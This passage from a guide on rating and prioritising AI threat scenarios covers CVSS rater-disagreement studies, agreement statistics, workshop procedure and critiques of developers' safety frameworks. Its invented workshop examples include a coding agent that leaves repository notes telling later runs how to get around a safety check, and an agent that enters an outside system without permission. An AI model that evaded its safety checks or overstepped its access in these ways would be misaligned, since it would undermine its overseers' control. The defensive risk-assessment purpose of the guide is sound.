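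The result is also limited in scope. The 12 experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, and they probably knew many of the scores they were told to ignore. Their agreement with the equation doesn't show that high-scoring flaws do more damage in practice. Choosing the closest possible scores also gives the smallest gap that the experts' order allows. And 2,430 rarer types remain untested, which matters for AI agents because their flaws may be unusual.

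### Moving each rating by one level

A second test shows how much the priorities depend on small disagreements. The team moves one rating up or down a level, keeps the other fixed, and notes whether the priority changes.

It can do this for the whole table before the workshop. Moving likelihood by one level changes the priority in six of 20 possible cases, and moving impact by one level changes it in 13 of 20. No single step moves a scenario by more than one priority level. A jump from Low to High would be a sign of a badly designed table.

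After the workshop, the team repeats the test on its own scenarios.

| Scenario | Priority | Likelihood one lower | Likelihood one higher | Impact one lower | Impact one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Stolen signing keys | Critical | High | Critical | High | – |
| 5. Backdoored model | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| 6. Entry into an outside system | High | Medium | Critical | Medium | Critical |
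| 1. Leaked customer record | High | Medium | High | Medium | Critical |
| 3. Poisoned knowledge base | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| 2. Undue refunds | Medium | Medium | – | Low | High |

Of the 20 possible moves, 14 change the priority. Multiplying the ratings and using the four bands from *STRIDE-AI* would reduce that to 11. But a low count isn't enough to recommend a rule, because a rule that called every scenario Medium would have a count of zero.

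With the team's table, nine of the ten impact moves change the priority, while five of the ten likelihood moves do, compared with seven under multiplication. The impact ratings therefore again deserve most of the discussion.

The test also shows where more evidence would help. For scenario 6, every move changes the priority, so the team should study the coding agent's logs before settling its likelihood. For the backdoored model, raising the likelihood from 1 to 2 would make no difference, so the team can stop debating it. But the team shouldn't use these results to redesign the table, because everyone now knows which scenarios would benefit.

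### A promise without a method

The largest AI developers also struggle to state their criteria in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored the developers' 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

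One criterion is whether a company gives priority to the most severe and probable risks. In its framework at the time, Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it had mapped out the "most likely and consequential threat models". It scored 25% because it didn't explain how it determined likelihood or severity and didn't publish the resulting scores, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise.

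These scores apply to documents, and a company may work more carefully than its policy requires. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement. But other people can't check a ranking without a written method, so the lack of one is a weakness even if the company's private reasoning is good.

Anthropic has since rewritten the framework. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, requires a public risk report every three to six months. Each report must document the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and analyse the risk that remains after the company's safeguards. One of Anthropic's reports has an appendix headed "Threat model criteria". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the August 2026 report as covering three threat models: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical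 and biological weapons. According to the post, the report sets out the first more formally than the other two.

This answers part of the criticism. Anthropic must now say how it chooses its threat models, but the main text of the policy still has no general scale for likelihood or severity. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. That is understandable with new capabilities, but a company can still define how bad an outcome has to be. The policy does this in one place, limiting a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to those that could cause events at least as bad as Covid-19.

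Such documents increasingly have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Unless the law also says how specific a company's promises must be, such a rule could encourage vague ones, since a company is less likely to break a promise that nobody can measure.

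### Threats that the sheet did not foresee

Fixed criteria can miss new threats because they reflect the threats people knew about when they wrote them. Frontier developers' frameworks suggest that this is a real danger. Stelling and colleagues found that most of these frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and that they tended to focus on categories chosen in advance.

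Suppose the invented workshop finds that the coding agent can leave notes in the code repository that later runs of the agent read and obey. One run could then pass on a way around a safety check. The team can't yet name a loss, so it rates the impact 2 and the likelihood 3, which gives a Low priority. Most people at the workshop think this is wrong, because the notes could weaken controls that several other ratings depend on.

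The head of security raises the priority to Medium for three months without changing the ratings, and records that reason. After the workshop, the team considers a new anchor for impact that covers the loss of a control, tests it on known cases, and issues version 1.1 of the sheet with a date and an explanation. The override deals with the present scenario, so nobody has to rewrite the scale while arguing about it.

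Revisions can also weaken the criteria. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic relaxed one of its security thresholds before releasing a model that had to meet it. They argue that a company should justify such a change in advance with a risk analysis, and that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is learning or backsliding. Anthropic's policy now requires the board to approve changes and the company to record them in a public log. The log lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. With revisions this frequent, readers need the reason for each change as well as its date to judge whether the standard has changed.

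The record of overrides can guide the next revision of the table. If the head of security keeps raising the priority of scenarios in the same cell, that cell probably needs a higher priority. If most overrides lower a priority in the week before a deadline, the company should look at its deadlines and its managers before it changes the table.

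## How far raters disagree, and why

Two people in a workshop can rate the same scenario differently even when they use the same criteria sheet. The most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws, which are narrower than threat scenarios and usually better documented.

### 196 people and eight flaws

Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had, on average, more than six years' experience with it. Each rated four of eight flaws under version 3.1. The table shows where they disagreed most.

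| CVSS metric | What raters had to decide | Flaw | How they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | Roughly 60% no and 40% yes each time |
| User Interaction | Does a victim have to do something? | Malicious code planted in a web page, which runs when anyone visits | 57 yes, 40 no |
| Attack Vector | Does the attack come over a network or start on the victim's computer? | A malicious PDF that exploits Adobe Acrobat | 59 on the computer, 39 over a network |

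One participant said of Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". FIRST has since dropped that metric. Attack Vector is confusing because similar attacks have different official ratings. An attack that uses a malicious PDF is rated as local if it exploits Acrobat, but as network if it exploits the Chrome browser.

These splits affect the final severity. *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the file of raw counts that Wunder and colleagues published, shows how 99 people rated a missing protection for login cookies. Their answers produced a severity of None for seven people, Low for 18, Medium for 46, High for 26 and Critical for two. Two of these people picked at random would have a 32% chance of agreeing on the severity. For the other seven flaws, the chance ranges from 36% to 51%. The researchers chose metrics and flaws that experts had called troublesome, so agreement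 might be higher on a random sample of flaws.

### What experience explains

Years of working with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often people chose the official answers. Experience, self-rated expertise, training and opinions about CVSS together explained only about 12% of the variation. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. Only about a dozen participants had taken FIRST's course, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of training.

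In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) found that some knowledge of security helps people rate flaws accurately. They gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws and compared the answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. The security students and professionals were 30% to 60% less likely to make an error than the computer science students. The professionals were clearly better than the security students only on the User Interaction metric.

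Within the professional group, each extra year of experience was associated with about a fifth fewer errors on two metrics. This seems to contradict the later survey, but these professionals were new to the current version of CVSS, while most people in the survey used it routinely, so general experience may have mattered more for the professionals. The group was also small. For a workshop, the two studies suggest that it's worth including people who understand security, but that replacing them with more senior people would do little for consistency.

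Wunder and colleagues therefore recommend changes to the scoring system. They want FIRST to gather its guidance on difficult cases, now spread over three documents, in one place and to build more of it into the online calculator that 77% of participants use. They also want clearer definitions of the disputed metrics and a rule for weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, such as the missing cookie protection.

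### Ratings of AI threats and harms

The study closest to a threat-model workshop is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). It lists 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. Eight raters scored 25 of the threats with AIVSS, and pairs of raters agreed on the severity band 92.3% of the time.

That is far better than the CVSS results, but the conditions were favourable. The raters worked through two examples first, and everyone assumed the same system design. The formula also calculated the bands from their answers, so two raters could answer differently and still get the same band.

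*Farsight* (2024), which describes a tool for anticipating the harms of AI applications, reports much worse agreement. Seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters to each harm. They said how strongly they agreed that "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe". Their agreement with each other averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The statements did not specify a time period or define "severe", which probably explains part of the disagreement.

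Neither study observed a team rating scenarios for its own system. Such a team knows more about the system than outside raters do, but its members' budgets and deadlines depend on the result.

### Four causes of disagreement

Raters can disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts, read the scale differently or hold different values. One person's ratings also vary from day to day, and the remedy for any of these differences depends on its cause.

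| Cause | Example from the invented workshop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | One person thinks the signing keys are on the coding agent's computer, and another thinks someone moved them last month | Check where the keys are |
| Different readings of the scale | For the undue refunds, one person rates a typical refund and another rates a bad month | Clarify the scale |
| Different values | Two people expect the same damage in scenario 6, but one thinks breaking into a stranger's system is much worse than the other does | Have the manager responsible for the risk decide |
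| Random variation | One person rates the leaked record 3 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon | Combine separate ratings from several people |

When raters disagree about facts, their scoring can look careless. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) searched 124,034 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for flaws with similar descriptions but different CVSS scores, and found 12,866, about a tenth. The entries differed most often on Privileges Required, the metric that records what access an attacker needs beforehand.

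Three of the entries described flaws in the same backup program in identical words, but scored 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. When the researchers looked up the original reports, they found three different flaws, each with a reasonable score. Somebody had probably copied the first description into the other two entries. Discussing how to score them more consistently would have made the database worse. The software used to group the descriptions also made mistakes, so some of the other entries may not be inconsistent either.

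Even people who use a scale every week often read it differently. In the raw counts from the CVSS survey, 121 of the 196 participants said they consider a realistic scenario when they rate impact. Only 65 chose the reasonable worst case, which is the official rule. Someone who follows the rule will tend to give higher ratings than a colleague who doesn't. The expert in NIST's test who rated everything backwards is an extreme case of the same problem.

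People may still disagree about values after they have settled the facts and definitions. The clearest evidence comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They had similar training and shared instructions, but their agreement scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual acceptable minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage.

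Interviews showed that one of the psychiatrists put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings erases the reasons behind them. A workshop has the same problem if one person gives scenario 6 a 5 on principle and another gives it a 3, because the average of 4 may represent nobody's view. A company still needs a single priority, so someone has to choose between the positions, and the record should show the disagreement.

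### The same person, nine months later

The CVSS survey also gives an idea of how much ratings vary at random. Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. The 68% reported earlier is the share of participants who changed the severity level of at least one of the two original flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

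Of the ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell. If the participants had all learned something new about the flaws, or if CVSS users in general had become more cautious, most of the changes would probably have gone in the same direction.

Follow-up participants matched their own earlier severity level 57% of the time, while two people picked at random from the main survey would match about 42% of the time on the same four flaws. Much of the apparent disagreement between two people may therefore come from each person rating inconsistently over time. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up included only volunteers, and some may have changed their understanding of the rules in the meantime.

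Combining several ratings helps with this kind of variation, since one person's high rating tends to offset another's low one, but it doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding. If most participants rate a typical case when the sheet specifies the worst credible one, adding more people will only make the wrong rating look more certain.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of scenarios that two people rate the same. This percentage can be misleading, because two people who rate most scenarios high will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

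Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each rate 20 scenarios high or low.

| | Ben: high | Ben: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: high | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Ana: low | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

1. They agree on 12 + 3 = 15 of the 20 scenarios, or 75%.
2. Ana rates 75% of the scenarios high and Ben rates 70% high. If their ratings were unrelated, both would say high 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time.
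3. Both would say low 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, so they would agree on 60% by chance.
4. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Ana and Ben's 75% agreement is only three-eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so their kappa is 0.375.

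Kappa can also understate agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate the same 18 of 20 scenarios high. Of the remaining two, Ana rates the first high and the second low, and Ben does the reverse. They agree on 90% of the list, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a low kappa like this comes from one category dominating and doesn't necessarily mean poor rating. For the same reason, the usual labels for kappa, such as "fair" and "substantial", are unreliable when ratings are lopsided, as they often are in a workshop. A team that reports kappa should therefore also give the percentage agreement and the table of counts.

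### More levels and more raters

Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close, so it suits two raters using an ordered scale with three or more levels. With squared weights, which *Farsight* used, a difference of one level on a five-level scale counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four.

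The weights can change the result considerably. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, a different measure that also accounts for distance. For the Chrome flaw, 70 people chose Network and 29 chose Local, and the coefficient was 0.33. For a flaw in a banking app, 66 chose Network and 29 chose Adjacent (the same local network), and the coefficient was 0.75. The splits are almost the same, but Adjacent is next to Network on the scale and Local is one step further away.

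Squared weights also assume that the levels are equally far apart, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Krippendorff's alpha has a version that avoids this assumption. It also works with any number of people and with missing ratings, so it fits most workshops better than kappa. The general formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For ordinal ratings, the distance between two levels depends on how many ratings fall at those levels and between them:

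$$d_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of ratings at level g, and each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance. Suppose five people rate the six invented scenarios, and their 30 ratings include two at level 1, four at level 2, ten at level 3 and nine at level 4. The distance from 1 to 2 is 6 − 3 = 3, and the distance from 3 to 4 is 19 − 9.5 = 9.5. After squaring, a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts about ten times as much as one between 1 and 2, because far more of the ratings are at levels 3 and 4.

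By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong ones, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models.

### Too few scenarios for a precise figure

A workshop can calculate any of these measures, but the result will be rough. For Ana and Ben's 20 scenarios, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa from about −0.1 to 0.85. That range includes both chance agreement and very good agreement.

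With six scenarios, changing a single rating can halve kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate three scenarios high and two low, and Ana rates the sixth high while Ben rates it low. Kappa is 0.67, but if Ana changes one of her low ratings to high, it falls to 0.33.

Adding raters and scenarios helps, but less than one might hope. With eight raters and 25 threats, Aviv and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.802, just above the threshold for strong conclusions. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true value could be too low even for tentative conclusions.

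A small team learns more from plain counts, such as "all five of us were within one level on four of the six scenarios". It can then look at the other two scenarios and find out which cause led to the wider disagreement.

### Agreement is not accuracy

People can agree because they share the same mistake. In the CVSS survey, 112 people wrongly said that the Availability metric covers access to data as well as the running of the system. Only 74 gave the official answer, which leaves data out.

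Expert consensus can also differ from recorded incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking by community experts with one based on a large collection of incidents. The experts clearly ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th by incidents. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second by incidents. Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Agreement among experts therefore isn't enough to show that their ranking is right, although this comparison doesn't prove it wrong, because incident reports miss many successful attacks and only 17 risks were compared.

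The same caution applies to language models used as extra raters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares estimates from human experts with those from models simulating experts. The simulated experts varied less, which could mean genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated the same security scenarios as human experts and scored the risk 1.66 points lower on average. If the human experts were right, a company that replaced them with such a panel could get ratings that vary less but are generally too low.

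## Running the rating session

The order in which people speak can affect the ratings. If the head of security says "that's a 5" before anyone else has thought about the scenario, the others may start from 5 and adjust only slightly, or keep their doubts to themselves. The invented team therefore rates before talking, then discusses only the ratings that differ widely. With five raters and six scenarios, the session takes about two hours and 20 minutes.

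| Step | Minutes | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the list of scenarios is finished | 5 | Ending the search after a few alarming scenarios |
| 2. Read out each scenario's facts and assumed controls | 20 | Rating different versions of the same scenario |
| 3. Practise on two reference scenarios | 15 | Misreading the scale |
| 4. Rate the impact of all six scenarios, alone and in silence | 10 | Anchoring on the first number, or deferring to the most senior person |
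| 5. Reveal the ratings together, discuss wide gaps, and rate those scenarios again | 25 | Missing a fact that only one person knows |
| Break | 10 | |
| 6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for likelihood | 35 | Letting impact colour likelihood |
| 7. Check the recorded medians, spreads and reasons, and note detectability | 10 | Losing the reasons |
| 8. Apply the combination rule | 10 | Adjusting ratings to get a particular priority |

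These times allow for about three discussions per factor. A facilitator who doesn't rate keeps time, and another person takes notes.

### Finish the list before rating it

At a National Academies forum on securing AI systems, people kept saying they needed to focus on high-priority threats. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)* calls this worrisome and "quite possibly dangerous", for three reasons. People may prioritise whichever threats come to mind first. They may stop looking once they find a few that seem serious, or enough to use up the budget for fixes. And they may dismiss a threat after misjudging its likelihood or impact, and never come back to it.

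At the invented company, fixing the stolen signing keys and the backdoored model could easily use up a year's security budget. If the team had rated each scenario as soon as someone wrote it down, it might have stopped after those two and never thought of scenario 6, in which the coding agent enters an outside system with no attacker involved.

Shostack + Friends recommend answering "what can go wrong" before "what are we going to do about it", and setting priorities only as part of the second question. They also prefer a structured search, such as following the data through a diagram of the system. The invented team closes its list when a complete pass through the diagram adds nothing new. It adds any scenario that comes up during the session to the end of the list and rates it in the same way. Emergencies should not wait for a rating. If someone discovers that the signing keys are on a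 public web page, the company should remove them at once.

Priorities also depend on who sets them. According to the same post, much academic work on language model security has dealt with model theft. Preventing theft matters a great deal to the companies that build models, but it may be less important than preventing a model from helping someone plan a mass shooting.

### Who rates what

Nobody in the invented company knows everything needed to rate the leaked customer record, so different people supply different evidence.

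| Question | Who should lead | Evidence for scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would the harm be? | The system's owners and the staff who deal with customers | What a customer's record contains, and what a leak would cost |
| Would anyone try, and could they reach the system? | Security staff | About 50 malicious emails in last year's mail |
| How often would the model fail? | Model specialists | Four successes in 200 test attacks |

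Rating likelihood requires both security staff and model specialists, because likelihood depends on the number of attempts and how often they succeed. Whoever leads on a question presents the evidence without suggesting a rating. For example, a specialist would say "2% of our test attacks worked" rather than "I'd call it a 4", which the others could copy without weighing the evidence themselves.

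Participants other than the specialist also rate, and anyone who doesn't understand the question abstains. If only the specialist rated, nobody could notice the specialist's mistakes. Expertise is also a weaker guide to accuracy than it seems. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted their accuracy.

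Confidence is also a poor guide to whom to follow. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. In the reef study, participants gave ranges that were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The men's ranges did so 61% of the time and the women's 81%. Participants still recommended 85 men and only 37 women as experts, though this may partly reflect who works in the field.

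### Facts and practice ratings

The facilitator reads out each scenario with its time period, assumed controls and evidence, which takes about three minutes. Participants can correct the facts at this point but can't yet say how serious they think the scenario is.

The team then practises on two reference scenarios, which already have agreed ratings. One is the fake invoice for $8,000, with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4. The other is the departing employee who takes 3,000 customers' details, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3. Everyone rates both privately and compares the results with the agreed ratings. Someone who gives the invoice an impact of 4 has probably misread or reversed the scale, and can find this out before rating real scenarios.

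Defining both ends of the rating scale helps participants understand what the scores mean. Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, helped student teams rate security risks on a scale that ran up to 100. To save time, they mostly agreed on examples for the top of the scale and left out the bottom. One student didn't know whether 100 meant "Armageddon" or just something to look into, and students later recommended taking the time to define both ends.

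### Rating alone, one factor at a time

Participants silently write down an impact rating for each of the six scenarios. Everyone then reveals their ratings simultaneously, one scenario at a time. Nobody can anchor on someone else's rating, and junior staff commit to theirs before they learn what the head of security thinks.

The example team finishes all the impact ratings before starting on likelihood, because someone who has just rated the stolen signing keys 5 for impact may feel that a 1 or 2 for likelihood would make the danger sound trivial. Taking the scenarios in a different order the second time also helps. The teams that Tøndel and colleagues observed often confused how valuable something was with how exposed it was, so the example team keeps the definition of the current factor on the wall.

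The team discusses a scenario only if its highest and lowest ratings are at least two levels apart. A one-level difference is normal between people who understand a scenario the same way, and discussing each one would take the whole afternoon. The lowest and highest raters give their reasons first, because they are the most likely to know something the others don't, or to have misunderstood something.

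### The poisoned knowledge base

The five ratings for the likelihood of scenario 3 are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5.

The person who chose 1 thought that a second person had to approve every change to the help articles. The people who chose 4 and 5 thought that one of the company's 120 employees was bound to fall for a fake login page sooner or later. Both had taken the scenario sheet's statement that "only staff can edit the help articles" to mean that all staff can edit them.

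The facilitator asks the administrator to open the permissions page. It shows that six people in the support department can edit the articles, and nobody has to approve their changes. The high raters were wrong about the number of editors, and the low rater was wrong about the approval step. The team corrects the sheet, and everyone rates again in private. The new ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3.

The discussion was useful even though the median was 2 in both rounds, because nobody could have known in advance that the majority was right. If all 120 employees had been able to edit the articles, the three people with low ratings would have had to raise theirs, and the first median would have been too low.

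The mean fell from 2.8 to 2.2. If the team had averaged the first ratings and rounded to the nearest level, it would have recorded a likelihood of 3. With an impact of 4, that would have raised the scenario from Medium to High because of a mistake about permissions. The entry in the record reads:

> The group rated likelihood 2, with individual ratings from 2 to 3. Six people can edit the articles, and changes need no approval. The group checked this on the permissions page during the session. The likelihood should be rated again if more people get access.

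The last sentence gives the team a reason to come back to the rating, which the number alone would not do.

### A gap that facts do not close

Five people rate the impact of scenario 6, entry into an outside system, at 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. All five expect the coding agent to read and alter some of another organisation's files, staff to stop it within hours, and the owner to spend a few days restoring the files from backups.

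The two people who chose 2 count only the repairs. The other three think that entering someone's system without permission does lasting harm to its owner, even if the owner can repair everything. The anchor for level 4 includes lasting harm "to another organisation", but it's unclear whether this kind of intrusion counts. The team checks the facts, finds nothing in dispute, and rates again, but nobody changes their rating.

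Averaging the five impact ratings would give 3.2, which rounds to 3, a level nobody chose. With a likelihood of 3, the scenario is Low if impact is 2 and High if impact is 4. The average would make it Medium, a result neither side would have a reason to defend. The median is 4, but reporting it alone would hide that two of the five people strongly disagree.

The facilitator stops the discussion after eight minutes and writes down the question, both answers and the number of people who support each. The question goes to the managing director, who would have the authority to accept the risk if the higher rating were right. If a department head answered it instead, they could choose the rating that kept the decision in their department. The managing director sees the question but not the priority each answer would produce. Until the managing director answers, the team uses a rating of 4 and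 marks it as disputed.

The managing director chooses 4, reasoning that the company would consider the same intrusion into its own systems serious even after restoring the files. The record shows the original split beside the decision. The anchor needs clearer wording, but that can wait for the next version of the criteria sheet.

### Record the reasons, then apply the rule

The recorded rating is the median, which one extreme rating can't move far, unless a manager has decided the rating. The record also includes the lowest and highest ratings and one or two sentences of reasons. Detectability is used only to break ties and choose controls, so the security staff propose a rating for it and the others object if they disagree.

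The team looks up the priorities only after it has recorded every rating. If people could see that one more level would make a scenario Critical, they would argue about the deadline instead of the risk. After the lookup, a rating changes only if somebody produces a new fact or the person responsible settles a recorded dispute. Anyone who still thinks the priority is wrong can ask for an override, which leaves the rating unchanged.

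Tøndel and colleagues saw several of their teams lose important points from the discussion because nobody wrote them down. They recommend that one person record open questions, possible attacks and suggested fixes during the session, and that somebody be responsible afterwards for turning the results into work.

### Delphi and Protection Poker

Rating alone and then rating again comes from the Delphi method, which the Rand Corporation developed in the late 1940s for making forecasts. *Protection Poker* (Williams, Gegick and Meneely, 2008) describes the method. Participants make anonymous forecasts, see the group's results without any explanations, and forecast again. The second forecasts usually span a narrower range, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since people may move towards the middle simply because others are there.

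The software engineer Barry Boehm added discussion between rounds of the Delphi method and called the result Wideband Delphi. Programmers later turned it into a card game, Planning Poker, for estimating how much work a feature will take. Williams and colleagues adapted the game to security. For each planned feature, players choose one card for how easy an attack would be and another for the value of what an attacker could reach. They reveal their cards at the same time, the players with the lowest and highest cards explain their choices, and the group votes again until it agrees.

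They describe a Planning Poker session as dysfunctional if people simply go along with the most important or respected person. Revealing the cards together prevents this in the first round but not in the second, when everyone knows what that person thinks. The invented team therefore rates in private in both rounds. Unlike Protection Poker, it also doesn't multiply the two votes or require the group to agree.

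Williams and colleagues tried Protection Poker with about 50 students, who spent 40 minutes looking for flaws in a medical records program and 15 minutes rating them. The students drew five general lessons about security, compared with one or two in earlier years. The following year, the researchers' university, NC State, reported that a pilot at Red Hat IT had identified vulnerabilities and kept them out of the company's software, but it gave no figures.

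The later, more detailed study by Tøndel and colleagues covered six student development teams, 16 teams in a graduate security course, and several groups from industry. Facilitated sessions in the development teams lasted 50 to 70 minutes. Teams spent one to 17 minutes on each asset and two to nine on each feature, and usually needed two rounds of voting. At that pace, a team that discussed everything would struggle to get through six scenarios in an afternoon.

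Students valued the discussions, but three of the six development teams had members who dominated or stayed passive. The facilitators sometimes suggested compromise values to speed things up. Tøndel and colleagues concluded that consensus is often unrealistic and shouldn't be a strict goal. Their conclusion supports recording a disagreement like the one over scenario 6.

In the graduate course, 38 of 46 students who answered the questionnaire wanted to use the game again, compared with 15 of 30 in the development teams. Only one of the six teams played again without the researchers, and only once. Students in the development teams saw little effect on the security of their products, though four of the six projects had little that needed protecting. The study measured whether people liked the method and would use it, so it can't show whether their ratings were accurate.

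### Testing the method on the Great Barrier Reef

Accuracy is easier to test when somebody can later measure the right answer. Hemming and colleagues tested accuracy this way with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of Delphi. They asked 76 people 14 questions about future conditions on the reef, such as the number of starfish that divers would count in a survey. For each question, participants gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and stated how confident they were that the range contained the true value.

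The researchers randomly assigned the participants to eight groups and showed each group an anonymous graph of its members' estimates. The groups discussed the results by email for ten days, and 58 people then submitted or confirmed their final estimates in private. The researchers averaged each group's estimates and compared the averages with the measurements, which were available for 13 of the questions.

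| | Median individual's error | Median group's error |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| After discussion | 0.035 | 0.027 |

A perfect score would be zero. Combining the estimates improved accuracy before any discussion, and discussion improved it further, but by less. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time, up from 69%.

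Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The largest improvements usually came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, when the measured figure was 0.14. Two of the questions were also ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. The invented sheet's "only staff" is the same kind of mistake.

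The study had no comparison group that revised its estimates without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. Also, no budgets or deadlines depended on the participants' answers. There was little sign that participants followed each other. If anything, they clung to their own first estimates, typically changing only three of their 13 best estimates. The facilitator should therefore expect some people to keep a rating after a new fact has removed the reason for it, and can ask them what they would have chosen if they had known that fact from the start.

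Ratings on an ordinal scale call for a median rather than the averaging that suits quantities such as starfish counts. But workshops can use the finding that pooling all 58 people's estimates gave no better results than an average group of five to nine. The invented team of five is at the lower end of that range, so one absence would matter more than adding a sixth or seventh person.

IDEA has also performed well in forecasting geopolitical events, against both a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*). *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five elicitation methods for healthcare decisions, including IDEA and a modified Delphi, because the field has no prescriptive guidance on which to use.

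### Language models as additional raters

A language model can rate 100 scenarios in minutes, and its ratings aren't influenced by having a manager in the room. A small team could use them as a second opinion, but it is difficult to find out whether they are any good.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared how two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 405B, identified privacy threats in a face authentication system with seven data flows and a self-driving system with 14. Their results matched on whether a threat was present 78% of the time for face authentication and 71.5% for self-driving.

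This tested whether the models could find threats, but not how they would rate them. Two models can both list a data leak and still disagree about how urgent it is. There were no expert answers to compare with, so we can't tell from the result how many of the threats were real or how many both models missed.

The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because both models received the same passages from the same reference library for each data flow, like two raters given the same briefing. Savaliya and colleagues also used a loose rule for matching threats, merging two names if the words they shared made up more than a fifth of all the different words in them. "Unencrypted data transfer" and "data retention" would count as one threat, because they share one of four different words.

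They report chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.75 for the face authentication system and 0.69 for the self-driving system. These scores are hard to accept because, for yes-or-no answers with the agreement they observed, kappa can't be higher than about 0.58 and 0.47 respectively. The agreement percentages are therefore safer to use.

In the studies mentioned earlier, models rated security risks lower than human experts did, and simulated experts varied less than real ones. A company could easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

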